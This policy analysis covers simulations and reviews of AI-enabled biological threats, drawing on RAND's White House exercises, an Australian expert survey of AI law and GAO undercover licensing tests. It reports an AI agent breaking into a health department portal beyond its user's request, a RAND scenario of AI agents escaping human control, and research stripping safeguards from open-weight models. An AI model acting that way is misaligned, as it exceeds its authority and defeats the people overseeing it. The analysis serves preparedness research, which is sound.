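A year earlier, 24 senior people had taken part in an exercise alongside the same conference that simulated another AI-designed pandemic. FP Analytics, the research division of *Foreign Policy* magazine's publisher, ran the exercise with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development. FP Analytics' *Fighting ‘Smart’ Pandemics* (2024), published that April, describes the results.

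The organisers paired the players and gave them roles, including the governments of the United States, China, India and Kenya, the World Bank, WHO, and coalitions of drug companies and AI developers. In the first move, a new virus killed a fifth of the people it infected while false rumours about AI-designed vaccines spread online. In the second, seven months later, a vaccine was working and an anarchist group claimed responsibility for the virus. The group had recruited disgruntled scientists, stolen from a high-security laboratory and used AI tools.

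The players' assigned roles produced conflicts that NTI mostly left out of its account. The team playing Africa's disease control agency had too few respirators, and India's team had too little vaccine. The team playing the drug companies replied that global distribution was complicated and asked governments to work with them in advance. When the players learned that the outbreak was deliberate, their attention moved from supplies to security, and the team playing the UN's disarmament office triggered an international investigation. A real government would need to keep working on both supplies and security.

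After the role-play, the players called screening DNA orders an urgent and essential safeguard. NTI's commission didn't have that option on its list, so the two groups' first choices don't really conflict. The organiser's interests also show in the 2024 exercise. Its scenario included a fast AI-assisted vaccine effort, the players discussed a 100-day vaccine timetable that CEPI was already promoting, and the report recommends more investment in such work.

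The organisers of both exercises decided in advance when a vaccine would arrive, about seven months into the 2024 scenario and 13 months into NTI's. The 2024 exercise came closer to testing a response because players had to bargain over scarce supplies, but neither exercise gave players a cabinet to persuade or laws to cite.

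## RAND's simulated White House meetings on an AI-generated virus

RAND has run a series of exercises that simulate a meeting of the most senior security officials in the US government. In ten of them, the players had to advise the president during a pandemic caused by a virus made with AI, a task the players in Munich did not face. Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* that 119 people took part and that their advice depended on four judgements about the threat.

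RAND calls the series Day After AGI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI system that can do any intellectual task a person can, though researchers disagree about the definition. Some of the scenarios involve less capable AI. RAND reasons that the effects of such systems are too uncertain for the government to deal with mainly through rules made in advance, so policy will probably develop through crises. Dark Winter, an earlier simulated council, fits this view, since its warnings reached the vice president only after the attacks of September 2001. Rich Girven, a co-author of the Viral Uplift report, says the aim is preparedness rather than prediction.

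### A two-hour meeting

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) explains the format in detail, but its own scenario is about AI agents that escape human control and attack computer systems and machinery.

Ten to 16 players act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, which advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the national security adviser and chairs the meeting. Players need no preparation. They represent the interests of their assigned departments but don't have to imitate anyone who has held their role.

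The exercise has two moves. In the first, a specialist briefs the committee on intelligence reports and public information, and the players ask questions. They then discuss what the government should try to achieve, go through courses of action that their imaginary staffs have drawn up, and make a recommendation to the president. By the second move the crisis has usually got worse, and the players reconsider their earlier advice and advise the president again. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to what the government could have done to prevent it.

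The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players must assume that politics, technology and known weaknesses are otherwise much as they are today. They therefore can't rely on a new agency or a law that Congress hasn't passed.

Note-takers record the judgements the discussion depends on, the capabilities players wish they had, and the playbooks they need, which are plans that set out who does what in a particular kind of crisis. RAND analysts then compare the notes from every run of the same scenario.

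In two hours, 12 players would have only ten minutes each to speak, even without the briefings, whereas Dark Winter's council met three times over two days. RAND chose a light format so that it could repeat the exercise with many different people. The prepared courses of action also save time, but a hurried group may not think of an option that its staff left out, just as DNA screening was missing from the list in Munich.

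The simulated White House staff may also be more capable than the real one. The Trump administration's biodefence team has shrunk and its new safeguards are late, according to a *Washington Post* article summarised by Homeland Security News Wire. Participants in RAND's exercises always receive the briefing and the options on time, so the exercises can't show whether the White House still has enough specialists to write them.

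### An accident and an arms race

In the Viral Uplift scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a global pandemic. The committee has to deal with the pandemic while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons.

In Dark Winter and Munich, somebody released the virus on purpose. Threatening to punish attackers can't prevent an accident, though laboratory safety rules might. Threats could still influence the race, because governments and terrorist groups choose whether to join it. The pandemic could also make the race worse by showing how much damage such a virus can do.

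Both parts of the premise go beyond the current evidence. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND's Steph Guerra says that AI is advancing very fast in biology but that most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed. Cross and Carus, in an article summarised by CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, expect trouble from a few "persistent problem actors" rather than a general race to build biological weapons. They accept that AI can lower some barriers, but think the biggest practical obstacles are still real-world testing and delivery.

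The scenario can still be useful, since governments need plans for events they consider unlikely. But RAND wrote the race into the scenario, so the discussions aren't evidence that one is coming.

### Four judgements behind the advice

RAND's summary of the exercises doesn't match each judgement to a particular recommendation, but the implications of different answers are fairly easy to work out. In the Robot Insurgency exercises, the response players wanted depended on who had launched the cyberattack. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese moves, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They thought the government could not realistically do both.

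In Viral Uplift, players had to judge whether AI is a force multiplier for biological threats, letting more people do what experts can already do and do it faster, or a game changer, making possible something that no expert could have done. An adviser who sees AI as a force multiplier would mostly expand existing defences, such as hospital capacity, vaccines for known diseases and checks on suppliers. One who sees it as a game changer would expect those vaccines to fail, and would spend more on detecting unfamiliar agents and developing treatments from scratch.

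War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, by a researcher who works on AI and bioengineering, comes close to the force-multiplier view. It argues that AI already surpasses experts at certain design tasks, but can't invent a wholly new virus or let an attacker do without the ordinary biology supply chain. The most important defence would then be the ability to stop pandemics of known viruses, with a few AI-specific additions. That is a sensible basis for the next budget but a less safe one for a ten-year plan, because it depends on the tools' current limits.

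Players also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Restricting models could mean vetting users or withdrawing a system from the public. This doesn't require the government to know who the attacker is, but it inconveniences every legitimate user and does little about copies that people have already downloaded. Pursuing potential attackers means more spending on intelligence, police work and sanctions. It leaves most scientists alone, but fails against anyone the intelligence services haven't noticed.

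Cross and Carus would prioritise intelligence and defences against a limited number of capable states. That approach could miss an accident like the one in RAND's scenario, because a careless laboratory may not be on any list of hostile actors. Intelligence work and restrictions can also complement each other, since restrictions work best against people with few resources and intelligence is more useful against states.

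The judgement about deterrence and escalation is when the United States should threaten or use force. It could act when a state starts seeking an AI-designed weapon, when the state has one, or only after the state uses it. An adviser who favours acting early might recommend sabotage or a military strike, which could start a war over a laboratory that only makes vaccines. An adviser who prefers to wait for clearer proof would put more effort into warning and defence, but a rival might finish the weapon in the meantime.

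Players in another of RAND's scenarios, Cyber Surprise, tended to favour acting early. They learned that China had built a powerful AI system for cyber operations, then faced a wave of attacks that might or might not have come from it. According to Faster, Please!'s *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a commentator's account of the six sessions, many players argued for sabotaging the system or using American access to Chinese networks before that access was lost, despite having little reliable intelligence about what the system could do. The fear of losing a race could push players the same way over a biological weapon. But players can recommend sabotage more easily than officials, who would have to deal with any retaliation.

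The last judgement was how to weigh security against scientific and commercial progress. An adviser who puts security first might close public databases and restrict the strongest biological AI tools to a few approved laboratories, while one who favours progress would leave most of these open and rely more on detecting outbreaks and treating the sick. Guerra suggested to Axios that the government could pay for large projects to produce medical data, with tiers of access so that only legitimate scientists receive the data that is easiest to misuse. She worries more about open data and tools from universities than about drug companies, which already keep much of their data private.

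A pandemic makes this choice harder because vaccine developers may need the same kind of AI that helped create the virus. Axios reports that in August Anthropic said Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, an important step in drug development, but that the company was keeping such abilities out of general access in its most capable model. An order to shut down biological AI would have to exempt vaccine developers, as well as the hospitals in the Norvia example, and someone would have to decide within hours who qualified.

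The four judgements are connected, because a player who thinks AI changes everything has more reason to restrict models, act early against rivals and accept harm to science. Much of a group's disagreement may therefore come from differing views on how powerful AI is. If so, better measurements of AI's biological abilities would help the committee, although players would still disagree about when a threat justifies force.

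### Surveillance first

The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also asked for ways to monitor and analyse the spread of AI-enabled weapons, and for more intelligence and counterintelligence. Shenk and colleagues propose playbooks that would use these capabilities to deal with the four issues.

Surveillance is a good first choice partly because it helps whichever view of AI is correct. Players in Robot Insurgency called such measures "no-regret" responses, because the government could take them without knowing who was responsible. Surveillance also doesn't restrict anyone's research. But it has to detect diseases nobody has seen before, and it gives warning only after people or animals are infected. Monitoring weapons programmes could give earlier warning.

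More money alone may not provide this. The United States spent about $700 million on early warning of pathogens in 2019, according to *Mapping America's Biosurveillance* (2024), a guide from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. Yet the country had no reliable national figures on infections until well into the Covid-19 pandemic. IFP describes the work as still fragmented across federal bodies. When GAO asked 18 experts how to improve surveillance of emerging diseases, a key theme was unifying these efforts. Their suggestions included common data standards and a leadership group drawn from several sectors.

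A player who asks for early warning identifies a real need but doesn't settle who should run the system. The actual Principals Committee would have to specify which agency receives an odd result from a hospital in Ohio, and whether that agency must tell the FBI. These questions would suit a functional exercise, in which a controller could send the result and time how long it takes to reach the White House.

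### What ten runs add

A single exercise can miss a problem because nobody in the room happens to think of it. Suppose that one group in five would raise a certain problem. One exercise then has a 20% chance of revealing it, but the chance that at least one group raises it in ten exercises is much higher:

1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89, or 89%

Repeating the exercise with different groups also makes it less likely that one forceful player decides the result. If a former general persuades her colleagues to threaten a strike, nine other groups can show whether people usually threaten one without her.

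Agreement among the ten groups is limited evidence of what other groups would recommend. Even if all ten had made the same recommendation, a sizeable minority of similar groups might disagree. If 26% of such groups would disagree, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that all ten agreed. The groups also aren't fully independent. In the Robot Insurgency series, RAND started with officials whose offices dealt with AI policy or national security, then added people recommended by invitees and its own experts. If Viral Uplift's players were recruited through the same network, they may have shared assumptions that a hospital manager or a state governor would question.

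The mix of players can also vary widely between runs. One Robot Insurgency group of 12 had nine junior analysts and one current or former official, while another consisted of 11 current or former officials. Across the four groups, 17 of the 50 players had worked in government. This variety helps RAND collect ideas but makes it hard to know why two groups reached different conclusions. RAND also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario between runs to sharpen the discussion, which is reasonable but makes the groups slightly harder to compare.

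RAND's own staff write the scenario, run the discussion and interpret the notes every time, and an error in the premise would affect all ten groups. The note-takers also look for capabilities and playbooks, so the reports were likely to list some. Players made similar requests in RAND's other scenarios, including those in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, which concern a Chinese campaign to exploit American unrest over AI.

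| Scenario | Runs | What players or authors wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Viral Uplift | 10 | Biological surveillance and early warning, monitoring of weapons programmes, more intelligence, playbooks |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | Rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, tougher infrastructure, a response plan |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | Playbooks for protecting infrastructure, limiting economic damage and working with allies |
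| Societal Warfare | 7 | Rapid attribution, information-sharing between agencies, playbooks |

RAND has also published two reports that each combine 26 games. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers economic disruption. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers games held between June 2025 and February 2026. Both again list desired capabilities and playbooks.

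The players' request for a plan is weak evidence about biology in particular, because people who have just spent two hours improvising will nearly always wish they had one. The government may still lack plans for all these crises. The players' preference for disease surveillance is more informative because it is specific to this threat.

RAND could learn more from the same number of runs by deliberately varying one fact between groups. It might tell five groups that experts could have made the virus without AI, and five that they could not. If the groups who thought AI was essential recommended stricter controls on models, RAND would have direct evidence of how that judgement changes the advice. Five groups on each side would reveal only a large difference, but according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* page, its centre has run hundreds of simulations, so it could probably manage more.

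### From the exercises to a strategy

On 14 and 15 January 2026, before it published the exercise findings in April, RAND held a workshop in Washington with the organisation Helena on ways to prevent such a crisis. The 22 participants included AI researchers, business leaders, biosecurity experts and ethicists. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes how small teams developed safeguards for different points at which AI could contribute to biological harm, including the models themselves, supply chains and gaps in governance. The teams also had to say what each safeguard depended on, how it might fail and who would be responsible for it. Their plans were preliminary, but more developed than the request for a playbook in the two-hour exercise.

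Several people who wrote the workshop report, including Guerra, then wrote the defence-in-depth strategy that RAND published on 18 August. In RAND's podcast interview *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra says that before joining RAND she worked on biosecurity in the White House and, at NIST, built up the federal government's ability to test AI models. The strategy's nine measures fall into four groups.

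| Purpose | Number of measures | What they include |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools | 3 | Safeguards for open-source models, managed access to sensitive systems |
| Screen products and customers | 1 | Wider checks on materials that could go into a weapon |
| Deter attacks | 3 | Early warning, attribution, rapid response to outbreaks |
| Detect misuse | 2 | Real-time monitoring of how people use AI models, sharing of warning signs |

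Early warning, the players' first choice, appears here as a form of deterrence, because an attacker has less reason to release a virus if the country would detect and contain it quickly. This may work against a state that wants a military advantage. It seems less likely to work against a group like the one in the Munich scenario, which wanted a pandemic and expected to survive it, and deterrence can't prevent an accident. Quick detection would still save lives in all three cases.

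The exercises may have influenced the strategy, but RAND doesn't show that they did. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* describes a method of comparing what different attackers could do at each step towards a weapon, then looking at which safeguards would hinder them. A team using that method could have put early warning on the list without any input from the players.

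The strategy also points out that someone preparing an attack may approach several AI companies, DNA sellers and equipment suppliers, each of which sees only one ambiguous request. Together the requests could form a clear warning, but no single company or agency can run the system needed to combine them. Organisers could test this in an exercise by giving one invented clue to each of six companies and agencies and seeing whether anyone puts them together before the scenario's first patient falls ill. The players would also have to decide what they may legally share about a customer who has probably done nothing wrong.

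RAND warns that some of the measures will take years to build and that several lose their effect if the United States acts alone. It calls for governments and companies to coordinate with each other, but it cannot compel either to take part.

### Red-teaming models, and the missing federal exercise

In July 2026, a month after holding a public meeting on AI and biological threats, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense called for "structured red-teaming", meaning tests of AI models for dangerous capabilities, alongside standard benchmarks, repeated uplift trials and secure places to do the most sensitive work. The commission wants datasets, testing facilities and experts in place before a crisis, but its addendum does not ask the government to rehearse its own response.

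Recent, trustworthy tests of AI models would still help a real Principals Committee, because its members could spend less time arguing about whether AI is a game changer. The Commission also ranked surveillance, forecasting and the detection of unusual disease patterns first among its investments, which matches the RAND players' first choice. But the Commission is a privately funded body of former senior policymakers, as the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* explains, so it can only recommend a budget for Congress to pass.

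Neither the Commission's addendum nor RAND's announcement of its strategy mentions a federal exercise on an AI-enabled biological attack. An agency may have held one in secret, and would have had good reasons to classify parts of it. RAND's exercises included senior government officials, but RAND organised them, and no department is accountable for the findings.

Some events have been similar to RAND's meetings. In 2023 members of Congress and their staff joined experts and officials from international organisations in two biological simulations in Washington, according to FP Analytics' *Battling Biothreats* (2023). A congressional caucus on pandemic preparedness co-hosted them with the Commission's support. The Pandora Report (2026), a biodefence newsletter, describes a wargame, CLW-II, that began as a military logistics problem. In its last move, players faced attacks on airports in several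 American cities and an emerging biological incident at the same time, and had to find medical care for soldiers and civilians. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, is studying how to prepare for new biological threats that AI makes possible.

Serving officials in Europe have used RAND's format for another AI crisis. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members responding to criminals who were using a government-backed AI model for cyberattacks.

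The White House could run a similar exercise with a biological scenario and two hours of its principals' time. It would learn more if the government's own biodefence staff had to write the briefing and the options overnight, because RAND has always given its players both ready-made.

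## The Australian stress test of AI law

RAND's players had to work within existing American law. In August 2025 Good Ancestors, an Australian charity concerned with long-term risks, asked 64 experts whether Australia's existing measures were good enough. Its AI Legislation Stress Test covered five threats from AI, two of which could involve a biological weapon. For each of those two, more than four in five experts rated the government's measures inadequate. The survey assessed the rules and did not test how responders would manage an outbreak. Fifteen months later the government promised binding rules for the most advanced AI models, but a hacking incident had prompted the announcement.

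### Five threats and three questions

Good Ancestors published the survey during a political argument over mandatory rules for high-risk AI. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, wanted ministers to pause their plans for these rules until they had completed a gap analysis, a check of which AI risks existing regulators could already handle. Good Ancestors offered its survey as a contribution to that analysis. *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (The Strategist, 2025) explains that the survey applied the method of Britain's National Risk Assessment.

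The stress test defined five threats and included scenarios for them. For each threat, experts judged whether current government measures were adequate, how likely the threat was to cause at least "moderate" harm in Australia within five years, and how severe the harm could be. The scale below comes from Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Department of Home Affairs. An event can reach a given level on the scale by either its death toll or its cost.

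| Level of harm | Deaths | Economic cost (Australian dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1–8 | Under $20 million |
| Moderate | 9–40 | $20 million to $200 million |
| Significant | 41–200 | $200 million to $2 billion |
| Severe | 201–1,000 | $2 billion to $20 billion |
| Catastrophic | Over 1,000 | Over $20 billion |

The submission also gives the results. "Likely" means a chance of at least 55%.

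| Threat | Current measures inadequate | Moderate or worse harm likely within five years | Significant or worse harm if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Access to dangerous capabilities:** a model gives more people the knowledge to mount a cyberattack or build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | 84% | 33% | 77% |
| **Open-weight misuse:** someone removes the safety features from a model whose parameters anyone can download | 86% | 52% | 67% |
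| **Unreliable agents:** an AI agent does its task badly or invents results | 78% | 71% | 48% |
| **Unauthorised agents:** an AI agent competently does something its user never asked for | 80% | 47% | 43% |
| **Loss of control:** a developer can no longer control its own system | 93% | 18% | 74% |

The experts' top policy priority was access to dangerous capabilities. Of the 64 experts, 42% thought it could cause catastrophic harm, compared with 17% for open-weight misuse. The two inadequacy ratings, 84% and 86%, differ by about one expert.

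### How much of this is about biology

Neither rating is specifically about biological weapons. Access to dangerous capabilities includes hacking, and A$20 million of damage is enough to count as moderate harm. *Horizon 2* concentrates on hacking because it was written for a cybersecurity consultation, but one expert may have imagined a pandemic and another a disabled bank, and their answers can't be separated.

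A computer failure alone can far exceed that threshold. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025), a separate attempt to measure readiness for AI risks that used Australia as its trial case, mentions a faulty software update from the American company CrowdStrike. In July 2024 this accident cost Australia more than A$1 billion, which would count as significant harm on the survey's scale.

The likelihood and severity figures are also easy to combine wrongly. The article puts the chance of harm from dangerous capabilities at 40–50% over five years and the severity of that harm at 201 to 1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion of damage a year. The experts gave their odds for any harm above the moderate threshold, so the figures don't imply nearly even odds of an attack that kills hundreds of Australians. The experts could have thought an expensive hack quite likely and still had a much rarer pandemic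 in mind when they rated severity.

A government planning for an AI-enabled outbreak would need separate questions about biology, with deaths and costs kept apart.

### Where responsibility ran out

Regulators have a clear role when AI is part of something they already oversee. According to the stress test, the Therapeutic Goods Administration is best placed to deal with AI in medical devices, and the Civil Aviation Safety Authority with AI in aviation. Neither would have an obvious role if a general-purpose chatbot helped someone plan a biological attack. In its submission, Good Ancestors argued that no regulation required anyone to assess models for dangerous knowledge or prohibited releasing models that had it.

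The authors also considered the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, which covered AI infrastructure only if it served the government or other critical infrastructure. They wanted to extend the Act to all AI infrastructure. This might help protect data centres in Australia, but it would do little about a model that a company runs abroad or an attacker runs at home.

Users can easily remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Good Ancestors cites experiments by Dombrowski and colleagues in which models complied with fewer than about 5% of dangerous requests at first, and with about 95% after researchers removed the safeguards. Since nobody can recall downloaded copies, a rule would have to apply before release. Good Ancestors proposes regulating developers through an Australian AI Act. That would work better on a company that sells to Australian customers than on a foreign group that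 posts a free model online and has no office, staff or income in the country.

### Expert opinion as a test of law

The charity Good Ancestors supported an AI Act before it published the survey. It helps to organise Australians for AI Safety, which scored political parties at the 2025 federal election on whether they backed such an act and an AI safety institute (Australians for AI Safety, *Study reveals record-low public trust in Artificial Intelligence*). In November 2024, a Senate committee had also recommended a dedicated law covering general-purpose models (Parliament of Australia, *Final report*, 2024).

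The experts came from "top universities, law firms and AI labs", according to the Australians for AI Safety campaign's press release, *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025). Neither the release nor the authors' article explains how Good Ancestors recruited them. They were not a random sample, and people who already worry about AI may have been more willing to take part. For a random sample of 64, the margin of error on the 84% figure would be about nine percentage points, which would still leave a majority, but that calculation doesn't account for this possible bias.

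Good Ancestors lists the fields of expertise as AI, public policy, cybersecurity, national security and law. It does not list biology or public health, so it is unclear how many of the 64 knew the rules on importing biological material.

Respondents could also rate only the measures they had heard of. Australia has a government group on synthetic biology and AI called SYNAPSE, which the agriculture and home affairs departments chair together. Greg Sadler, who runs Good Ancestors and led the survey, said in May 2026 that the group had been working for over a year. If so, it already existed when the survey came out. A working group isn't a regulator and may have achieved little, but its existence weakens the claim that nobody in government was responsible for the problem.

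A rating of "inadequate" is an opinion about how the law would perform, not an observed failure. Experts could also choose that rating for different reasons. One might think that no law applied, while another might think that a good law applied but nobody enforced it. Parliament would have to fix the first problem, but a minister might fix the second with more staff.

Lawyers can tell these reasons apart by reading the rules. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) does this by recording the text of each provision, who it applies to, and whether it is compulsory or advisory. This method can show that a duty is missing, but not whether an existing duty is being neglected. Even a careful reading leaves some guesswork because, as academics at the ADM+S Centre point out, Australian courts have decided almost no test cases on AI in areas such as negligence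 and consumer law.

Regulators and security agencies could partly address these criticisms by repeating the assessment themselves, using the method, definitions and scenarios that the paper makes available for this purpose. Officials would know about unpublished work such as SYNAPSE's and have less reason to exaggerate the need for an AI Act, but they might judge their own agencies too kindly, as some British officials did before Covid-19.

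A rerun would be more useful if it collected more than ratings. The organisers could give each regulator the same scenario and a day to name the legal power it would use, the person who would sign the order, and the evidence that person would need. Outside lawyers could then check the answers. If three agencies each named one of the others, the organisers would have found a specific coordination failure that an average score would not show.

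### The AI Safety Institute and the National AI Plan

On 25 November 2025, three months after the survey, the government announced an AI Safety Institute. Good Ancestors and many others had asked for one. In EIN Presswire's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025), campaigners trace their calls for an institute back to 2023 and mention a letter from hundreds of people in March 2025. The Business Council of Australia also supported the idea. The survey may have added a little pressure, but nothing in the announcement suggests that it was decisive.

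The government released its National AI Plan a week later, on 2 December, as the University of Sydney's *Australia's national AI plan released* (2025) reported. The government rejected the survey's main conclusion, at least for now. Ministers avoided the mandatory rules for high-risk AI that the government had proposed, according to the Science Media Centre's *National AI plan shifts away from 'mandatory guardrails'*.

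The plan's chapter on safety, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, makes existing law the foundation for dealing with AI risks and doesn't mention the survey. Regulators keep responsibility for harms in their own fields and report any gaps in the law to the new institute. This is a sensible way to find gaps within a regulator's field, but it is less suited to threats outside every regulator's field, which was the survey's central complaint. The institute could identify such threats itself, since its job includes monitoring the capabilities of advanced models, but under the plan it advises and doesn't regulate.

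The chapter also briefly covers crisis response. Existing arrangements, mainly the Australian Government Crisis Management Framework, would guide the response to a major AI incident, and the government would "consider" how to manage AI-related harms under them. A tabletop exercise would be a fairly cheap way to find out which minister (health, agriculture or home affairs) expects to lead in an outbreak that may involve AI.

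### The request to screen imported DNA

On 4 May 2026, more than 125 people, including AI and biosecurity specialists, wrote to the agriculture minister, Julie Collins, asking for screening of the synthetic DNA and RNA that Australians order from abroad. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) later released the letter under freedom of information law.

Importers need a permit for this material, but the permit doesn't require them to buy from a supplier that screens orders. The signatories argued that the Director of Biosecurity could add this condition immediately under the Biosecurity Act 2015, with no new legislation. They made three requests:

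- **A condition on every permit:** the supplier must check orders for dangerous sequences and, if it finds one, verify who the customer is and whether the order is legitimate.
- **Background checks:** the department should give priority to applicants for higher-risk material when it applies an existing "fit and proper person" test.
- **A review:** the department should examine what import permits can't cover, such as synthetic DNA made in Australia and benchtop machines that let a laboratory make its own.

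The United States, Britain, the EU and New Zealand were also moving towards screening rules (Hopkins, 2026, *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*).

The signatories probably understate the cost. They argue that screening adds no burden for the regulator because suppliers do it before dispatch, but they also want somebody to verify that suppliers comply, and they want the department to run more background checks. Both tasks need staff, though they may well be worth the money. The department would also have to accept the signatories' reading of the act, under which unscreened DNA poses an unacceptable biosecurity risk.

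If their reading is right, part of the biological gap existed because the government wasn't using a power it already had. The survey was poorly designed to discover this, because it started with broad AI threats and asked for an overall rating. A biological stress test would work better if it followed one attacker through each step that needs permission or a purchase, and identified which official could block that step.

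Sadler promoted the letter, and Luke Freeman, the survey's co-author, signed it. But none of the letter's 16 endnotes cites the survey. Two weeks before the survey came out, The Strategist's *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response* (2025) had already suggested revising the rules on synthetic DNA. The two projects share people and an aim, but that doesn't show that one caused the other.

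The minister does not appear to have replied publicly by November 2026. The released emails show Good Ancestors arranging a meeting with the assistant technology minister's office two weeks after the letter, but the subject was copyright.

### The reversal of November 2026

In July 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an Office of AI and a set of AI standards. The Australian Academy of Science welcomed them in *To make AI work for Australia’s interests, we must invest*. In September, OpenAI told the government that one of its AI agents had broken into a health department website in June and taken information from a Medicare statistics portal.

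On 10 November the government announced that it would require companies with the most advanced models to have safety and security protections, and create a regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists duties to manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. The government had published no draft bill, start date or threshold for which models the law would cover.

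Albanese presented the regulator as a response to the breach, according to *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, an Associated Press report in Boston 25 News. The breach closely resembled the survey's example of an unauthorised agent, in which an AI system gathering market research breaks into confidential databases. The experts had therefore warned about this kind of incident, though it was not their top priority and the breach's direct effects were minor. The breach also gave ministers an actual case, which the survey couldn't, of a company taking about three months to tell them what had happened. It was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

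The new rules include much of what Good Ancestors wanted, but their timing suggests that the breach is much more likely than the survey to have prompted them. The government had the survey's results for more than a year and in that time published a plan without mandatory rules. However, the July announcement shows that ministers were already reconsidering before they learned of the breach. Years of campaigning may have helped by giving them a ready-made list of measures.

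The proposed duties could reduce both biological threats if evaluators test models for dangerous biological knowledge. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments. But a law limited to the most advanced models might not cover smaller biological design tools, and a foreign developer of open-weight models may not count as operating in Australia.

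The reporting duty may also be too narrow. A review of the OpenAI incident recommended that the government consider compulsory reports of AI systems that misbehave and of cyber incidents involving agents. A chatbot that answers a would-be attacker's questions about viruses may fit neither category, because it can do what its user asks without breaking into any computer system. Unless the drafters include that kind of misuse, a company could close the suspicious account in the Norvia example without having to tell anyone.

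## Undercover tests of licensing and of synthetic DNA rules

In an undercover test, someone with official authority tries to obtain a controlled item, and the people who are supposed to refuse don't know it is a test. This shows how rules perform in practice, whereas the Australian survey collected opinions about how they would perform. The fullest record of such tests is for radioactive materials in the United States, where GAO, Congress's audit office, tested the same licensing system three times. The record for synthetic DNA is much shorter, but in November 2026 the US government announced that a federal agency would test suppliers.

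### Why reading the rule is not enough

Many controls depend on one employee deciding whether to believe a stranger. A lawyer can confirm that the rule requires a check, and the employee will say in a tabletop exercise that she would carry it out, but neither shows what she does with a plausible application on a busy afternoon. She will probably look more carefully than usual at an application she knows is a test.

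Ordinary inspections can also miss weaknesses in licensing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses users of radioactive materials, but most states do this work themselves under agreements with the NRC, which reviews their programmes about every four years. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that one of three licensing offices failed an undercover test, even though its latest review had rated it satisfactory in every area. Another office passed despite having recently been under heightened oversight, partly because of problems with its licensing staff. Three offices are too few to show that the reviews are useless, but a good rating did not guarantee a careful decision.

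### The 2007 test

Hospitals, builders and oil companies all use radioactive sources. Officials worry that someone could put them in a dirty bomb, which uses ordinary explosives to scatter radioactive material. The International Atomic Energy Agency sorts quantities of this material into five categories and considers the top three dangerous. A category 3 quantity could permanently injure a person who handled it for some hours, and a category 2 quantity could do so within minutes to hours.

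GAO had warned in 2003 that terrorists might exploit weaknesses in licensing. The NRC agreed and referred the matter to a working group, and new guidance came out in December 2006, more than three years later. A Senate investigations subcommittee doubted that this was enough and asked GAO to check covertly. Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007) told the subcommittee in *Nuclear Security* that the investigators followed the professional standards for federal inspectors general and used only public information in their applications.

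The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed a fake company set up by undercover investigators, and two suppliers agreed to sell it a category 3 quantity of radioactive material. The investigators bought nothing, partly because they had nowhere safe to keep the material. They withdrew a second application, made to a state regulator, because of that regulator's normal procedure.

GAO told the NRC about its undercover test on 1 June 2007, and the NRC suspended its licensing programme at once. It issued stricter interim guidance on 12 June, a month before the Senate hearing. The permanent change began in September 2008, when the NRC told its own offices to visit every applicant they did not already know and to stop presuming that applicants were acting in good faith. The states had to make the same visits from March 2009.

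The NRC also thought GAO had exaggerated the danger. In a statement on the day of the hearing, NRC (2007) compared the radiation from the kind of bomb GAO described with that of a CAT scan of the chest and stomach. GAO replied in effect that a patient buyer with enough money could have collected much more material. The test could not settle this argument, because it showed that a buyer could get a licence but did not measure how much harm the material would do.

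### What the repeat tests found

The second test was part of an audit for Bennie Thompson, then the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee. In 2015 investigators applied to three licensing offices, with applications designed to fail if the offices followed the new guidance. Two offices refused, but the third issued a licence. Suppliers then agreed to sell the investigators a category 2 quantity, which is more dangerous than the quantity offered in 2007.

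Two of the three offices turned the investigators away this time, which is evidence that the reforms helped. But the sample is too small to show how often licensing fails, and GAO did not choose the offices at random. Even in a random sample, one failure in three would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

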